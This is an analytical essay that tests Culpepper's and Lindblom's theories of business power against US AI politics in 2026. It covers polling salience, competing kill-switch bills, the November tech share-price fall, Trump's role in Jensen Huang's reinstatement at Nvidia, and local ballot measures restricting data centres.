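In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business usually gets its way on issues the public mostly ignores and often loses on those it follows closely. He compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan dealt with hostile takeovers. Few voters follow takeover rules, so politicians relied on managers, who had the expertise and cared about the result. When the public does follow an issue, politicians compete for votes on it, and expertise and lobbying count for less.

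A simple calculation shows why. Let $m$ be the share of voters who favour a rule minus the share who oppose it, and $s$ the share who will decide their vote on the issue. If industry opposition costs a politician a share $b$ of the vote, backing the rule pays when

$$s\,m > b.$$

In the poll of Republican voters in May 2026, 77% favoured testing AI models and 13% opposed it, so $m$ is 0.64. If $b$ is 3%, backing the rule is politically worthwhile only when more than 4.7% of voters decide on the issue. A change in that share, $s$, can reverse the politics even if the majority stays the same size.

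The theory predicts that after July politicians would move towards binding rules, and that companies would make concessions and try to settle the matter in a less public venue than Congress.

The issue became salient. In a September poll by AP-NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". On 3 November, 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That figure overstates $s$, since a voter can call several issues major. The question also combined AI with data centres, and some respondents were probably thinking of their electricity bills. But even if only one in ten of those voters decided on the issue, $s$ would be 5.6%, still above the threshold in the example.

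By mid-September, members of Congress had responded by introducing dozens of bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). More than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed a caucus on AI safety. The companies also made concessions, at least on paper, by accepting outside audits.

Even so, no binding federal law on frontier models appears to have passed by early December, 136 days after OpenAI's admission. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement even on which ideas a final bill should contain. If the reports are right, a few executives stopped the FINRA-style regulator in August, when the intrusions were still in the news. That would also be some evidence against the theory.

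A defender of Culpepper could answer that the executives won in private phone calls, on a proposal most voters had never heard of. A particular decision can stay quiet even when the broader issue gets a lot of public attention. This is plausible, and it also explains why companies preferred an accord to a law. But it makes the theory harder to refute, because anyone can call a decision quiet after business has won it. A recorded vote in 2027 on a well-known bill would be a fairer test. If the bill failed because of industry opposition while public concern was still high, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

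### What else stopped a law

Lack of time was an obstacle as well as company influence. Congress had 105 days between OpenAI's admission and the election, and members spend much of August and October away from Washington. In September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, planned to ask the Senate to pass a kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably after it too. Any bill that does not pass by 3 January lapses and must be reintroduced.

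Members also disagree about who should be able to stop a model, even when they agree that someone should.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's kill-switch bill | Kennedy (Republican) | The company |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | The secretary of homeland security |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | The commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent |
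| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Congress, by banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a new agency exists |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | Nobody, but victims of hacking by agents could sue |

These differences also affect which committees and departments gain power. A single committee on AI could combine the proposals, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against creating one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee, then lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the idea.

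Preemption divides people who otherwise want the same safeguards. Obernolte and Trahan have not settled the question in their own bill, and Lieu has said he would reject any bill that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. Companies have a stake in this dispute, as do state legislators who want to keep their powers and members of Congress who sincerely want one national rule.

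Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency throughout these months, so divided government cannot explain the failure so far. It will matter from January, when Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to decide which bills get a vote, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to four Republicans to join them. Trump, who promised on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle" AI, could also veto the result. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

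## The share-price fall of autumn 2026 and dependence on AI investment

Several executives got their way in Washington in 2026 by phoning the president. Companies also have structural power, which influences governments even when they don't lobby, because governments depend on their investment. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of this power in his 1982 essay "The Market as Prison".

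### How investors can discipline a government

In a market economy, private companies decide most of what gets built and how many people get hired. Suppose a state plans strict limits on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Companies expect lower profits there, so they build less or go elsewhere. Construction workers lose jobs, the state collects less tax, and voters blame the governor for the weak economy. A governor who foresees this drops the plan before any lobbyist gets involved. Lindblom compared the market to a prison because the punishment is automatic. Nobody has to threaten the governor or even want to punish the state, because each company is only turning down an investment that no longer looks profitable.

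The theory is hard to test, because the clearest evidence for it would be rules that nobody ever proposed. The next best evidence is an official citing investment as the reason for a decision. Trump did so in November 2025, a month before his order against state AI laws. According to Gizmodo, he wrote that AI investment was helping to make the American economy the "hottest" in the world, and that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Growth Engine". He may have believed this, or he may have found it a convenient way to defend a policy he favoured anyway.

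In 1988 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein used a formal model to show that Lindblom's argument is too sweeping, because a well-designed tax on companies need not reduce investment. Suppose a company can spend $100 on equipment and expects to get $120 back a year later, a return of 20%. The government taxes the company's earnings at 25% but lets it deduct whatever it invests. The deduction saves the company $25, so the equipment costs it $75. A year later the company pays $30 in tax on the $120 and keeps $90. That is still a 20% return on $75, so the company has as much reason to invest as it would without the tax.

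The result changes if the government announces the tax today but starts it next year. The company then gets no deduction when it spends the $100 and still keeps only $90 afterwards, so it does better to wait. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that governments may depend on investors mainly while companies expect a policy that has not yet begun.

The effect of a safety rule on investment, like that of a tax, depends on how much it changes the expected return. Fortune (2026) cites a forecast by the investment firm Apollo that the largest cloud companies would spend about $646 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, or about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP). An audit rule that cost five developers $100 million a year each would come to less than 0.1% of that, and seems very unlikely to make any of them cancel a data centre. A long delay before release could cost far more, since a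 model earns much of its money before a better one replaces it.

### How much of American growth comes from AI

Official statistics have no category for AI, so economists have to define their own. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, adds up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracts the effect of imported equipment. It estimates that AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Other economists' estimates range from almost none of the growth to almost all of it.

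| Estimate by | Period | Contribution of AI or related investment to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman, a Harvard economist | First half of 2025 | 92% of all growth |
| An economist quoted in Fortune | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.3 points out of 2.5 |
| Goldman Sachs | All of 2025 | Close to zero |
| Soto and colleagues | Last quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points before imports, 0.14 after |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 points out of 2.1, after imports |

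Much of the disagreement is about imports. When an American company buys a server made abroad, investment goes up, but so do imports, and the two cancel out in GDP. US growth therefore depends less on the boom than the spending suggests, because it would lose little if companies stopped buying imported equipment.

AI investment also adds to GDP growth only while it keeps rising. If it is a share $a$ of GDP and grows at a rate $i$, it adds roughly $a \times i$ to growth. For example, investment worth 2% of GDP that rises by 35% in a year adds about 0.7 percentage points. If companies spend the same amount the next year, they add nothing to growth. A government may therefore dislike a rule that merely holds AI investment steady.

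If AI investment fell, some of the money and workers would move to other projects. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* cites reports that businesses cannot find construction workers because data centres employ so many. But it attributes much of the rise in consumer spending to richer households whose shares have gained value, which may be a more serious form of dependence. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if household wealth failed to grow in 2026, GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a point lower. A fall of about 7% in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, between June and December would be enough to stop household wealth from growing that year.

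AI companies make up a large part of that index. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, accounted for more than 7% of it in late 2025. Many Americans save for retirement in funds that follow the index, so they own AI shares without having chosen them. California relies heavily on income tax from high earners, many of whom receive part of their pay in shares, so a slump in technology shares soon reduces the state's revenue. A governor there therefore has a reason to worry about AI companies' share prices even if no AI company employs many voters.

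### Why shares fell in November

American share prices were already falling before the November congressional elections. In September the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in three years, according to Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, reached a record on 6 October and then slid. On 5 November, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, it fell 5.5%.

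Lee's Reuters report, *Investors wipe US$2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears*, attributes the fall to fears that the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction, higher interest rates that had made borrowing harder for smaller firms, and doubts that the enormous spending on AI would pay off. The $2.5 trillion in the headline is the loss on the Nasdaq 100, a narrower index, and equals about 8% of annual US GDP.

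| Company | Business | Fall on 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Chips | 17% |
| Nebius | Renting out AI computers | 15% |
| Applied Digital, Cipher Digital, IREN | Data centres | More than 14% each |
| CoreWeave | Renting out AI computers | 10% |
| Nvidia | Chips | 9% |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | 7.4% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | 3.6% |
| Amazon, Alphabet | Cloud computing and AI models | 2.2% each |

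Alphabet was among the smallest losers, although it owns Google and would have to obey almost any binding rule for frontier models. The biggest losers were companies that supply, own or equip data centres. This suggests that binding rules were not investors' main fear. Alphabet and Amazon had risen the day before because some investors hoped that slower construction would limit their spending, according to *Nasdaq 100 eyes $1.8tn loss as Democratic win sparks AI delay fears* (2026). The comparison is imperfect, since Alphabet has many other businesses and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public.

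Fear of slower construction and fear of expensive borrowing are harder to separate, because both hurt the same companies. CoreWeave's lenders were nervous. By 5 November, insuring $1 million of its debt against default cost about $127,000 a year, a record.

The timing also limits how much of the fall the election can explain. The Nasdaq Composite closed on 5 November nearly 12% below its record, and about seven of those twelve percentage points were lost before that day. Some investors may have sold in October because they expected a Democratic victory, but interest rates and doubts about returns were also concerns that month.

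The size of the fall is another reason to doubt that construction limits alone explain it. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the data centre capacity the United States expects to add in 2028. If a chip maker's value came from ten equal years of profit, all from American data centres, losing 30% of one year's profit would cut its value by 3%. An index of chip makers fell 12% that day, so investors worried only about construction limits would have had to expect about four such years. Companies could also move projects to other states or countries, which would reduce the loss.

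Expected limits on data centres probably explain part of the fall on 5 November and less than half of the total fall since October. Expected rules for AI models explain very little of it.

Anthropic's share sale also suggests that investors will tolerate some restraint. The Associated Press reported that the company went public on 19 November in the largest offering on record, about $81 billion. Five months earlier the government had forced its best models off the market, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, though they later swung widely. A government that hesitates to require audits for fear of scaring investors may be overestimating how easily they are scared.

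But structural power can operate even when officials misjudge why share prices fell. If they see prices fall after an election and conclude that limits on AI are dangerous, they may avoid all such limits, including inexpensive ones that investors would have ignored.

### Trump and Nvidia's board

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November. News reports had described affairs with an Nvidia executive who reported to him and with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. American intelligence agencies suspected the former Megaspeed executive of working for China, but Beijing has denied this. As late as 17 November the board said it did not intend to take Huang back, but it reinstated him on 23 November after Trump, Vice President JD Vance and other officials had lobbied its members over the weekend.

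Trump gave several reasons. He wrote that the country needed Huang for the success of "not only the Company, but the American Economy", and he told CNBC that China might otherwise recruit him, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). In the same interview, he acknowledged that the market's fall had "probably" affected his thinking, as Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* also reports. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says Administration Gave Nvidia Board 'Assurance' On National Security* adds that he considered Huang's long-term importance a bigger reason than the sell-off. He also rejected the idea that Nvidia was too big to fail.

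The order of events supports the explanation that falling shares influenced Trump. When Huang resigned, Trump publicly suggested Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, as a replacement. Trump became more convinced that Nvidia needed Huang after seeing how investors reacted and hearing from Elon Musk and other executives, according to Hindustan Times' *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back*.

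There are good rival explanations. Trump and Huang are friends, and Trump had defended him from the start of the board's investigation. Vance valued Huang as a champion of American open-weight models in the race with China. Trump also likes to intervene in companies, and pointed to the government's purchase of a 10% stake in the chip maker Intel. The historian Tevi Troy, quoted by Boyle, Green and Trentmann in *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or powerful backers*, expects Trump to court chief executives more now that he faces a Democratic Congress, because he can make deals with them on his own.

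Friendship cannot easily explain why Trump first proposed Cook. But Trump said he had wanted to call the board a week and a half earlier and held back because he might have failed. If so, the falling share price changed the directors' minds more than his. Lucian Bebchuk, who heads Harvard Law School's programme on corporate governance, thinks the share price and the president both put pressure on the board.

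The affair is a flawed test of Lindblom's theory because a scandal started the fall, not a government policy. Trump did not have to give up any rule to reverse it. His administration did make a concession, however, by assuring the board that Huang posed no national security risk while the Justice Department was still investigating whether Megaspeed had smuggled chips. On the same day, the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling to Megaspeed, so officials restricted a foreign customer but spared the American company whose shares were falling.

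Nvidia's shares rose 31% that day, to $165, and the S&P 500 rose 4.7%. Even if Nvidia still made up 7% of the index, its rise would account for only about two of those points, so many other companies' shares must have risen too. A president who had just seen this would find it hard to ignore the next fall. Yet Nvidia was still 31% below its October record of $239, and by a rough calculation it had lost a quarter of its value before Huang resigned. His return did not remove investors' doubts about interest rates, construction or the profits from AI.

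The affair may also affect future restraints on model developers. When the Commerce Department banned Anthropic's models in June, the company had no public share price, so nobody could measure the damage to investors. If officials imposed the same ban now, they would see the damage in the share price within hours.

### Why local voters refused what national leaders protect

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters overall went against the data centres. A group that campaigned against data centres estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent the local campaigns by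 about 100 to 1.

Few of the measures were complete bans. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six localities that voted to ban construction. Many other measures limit a site's electricity use, typically to 25 megawatts, or pause new projects for periods such as 180 days. Some only advise local officials. Bans were popular where they were on the ballot, and Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* puts support at 76% and 77% in two Ohio cities.

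These votes fit poorly with Lindblom's theory, which seems to predict that towns would be the most timid governments, because a company can move a project to the next county far more easily than to another country. Ohio also had more to lose than most states. UA.News' *US voters back data center restrictions in 40 votes* describes a planned campus there, where OpenAI has secured computing capacity, that may cost more than $500 billion. Even so, Ohio's voters passed all 21 restrictive measures on local ballots. Trump had said that communities that reject data centres would become "backwards and poor", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

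One explanation is that the harms are local and most of the benefits are not. Residents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland. A finished data centre employs few people, and a state that attracts one with tax breaks gives up some of the revenue. Suppose a data centre is worth $100 million a year to the country through growth, profits and share prices, and the town receives $5 million of this in wages and taxes but bears $10 million in costs. The town is better off refusing, so its voters may oppose a project that a president, who answers for the whole country, would support.

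The method of voting probably mattered as much. Salience matters much less in a ballot measure than in an election for Congress, because everyone's opinion on the issue counts, even if it wouldn't decide their vote for a candidate. Citizens started more than half of the measures. Lindblom's theory is about officials who fear that voters will punish them for a weak economy, and residents deciding a ballot measure have no office to lose.

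In parts of the South, elected officials signed secrecy agreements with technology companies, so residents could not learn important details of the projects. This is closer to the behaviour the theory predicts, though direct lobbying could also explain it.

Local limits may not reduce investment as much as investors feared on 5 November. Many states protect projects that already have approval, and the National Law Review expects those sites to become more valuable as new ones get harder to build. A company that sees a limit coming therefore has a reason to get approval early, unlike the company in the tax example, which had a reason to wait. Governments can also use limits to bargain. Amy Acton, who won the Ohio governorship, supports a "conditional moratorium" under which companies could build if they paid all the utility costs and used union labour. In the town example above, if the company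 covered $6 million of the local costs, the town would gain slightly and no longer have a reason to refuse, and most of the benefit would still go to everyone else. Przeworski and Wallerstein argued that something much like this was possible.

The measures show that the public can impose binding limits on the industry when it has a direct vote. But these limits apply to buildings, and none of the measures requires a company to test a model, report an incident or keep its agents inside a test environment.

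A better test of Lindblom's theory will come in 2027. Democrats who campaigned partly on a pause in data centre construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. About a quarter of the capacity due to open in the United States by 2030 is in Texas. Unlike a town's voters, a governor of Texas will answer for jobs and tax revenue statewide. If the new governors abandon the pause once companies start cancelling projects, the theory will look stronger than it did on election night.
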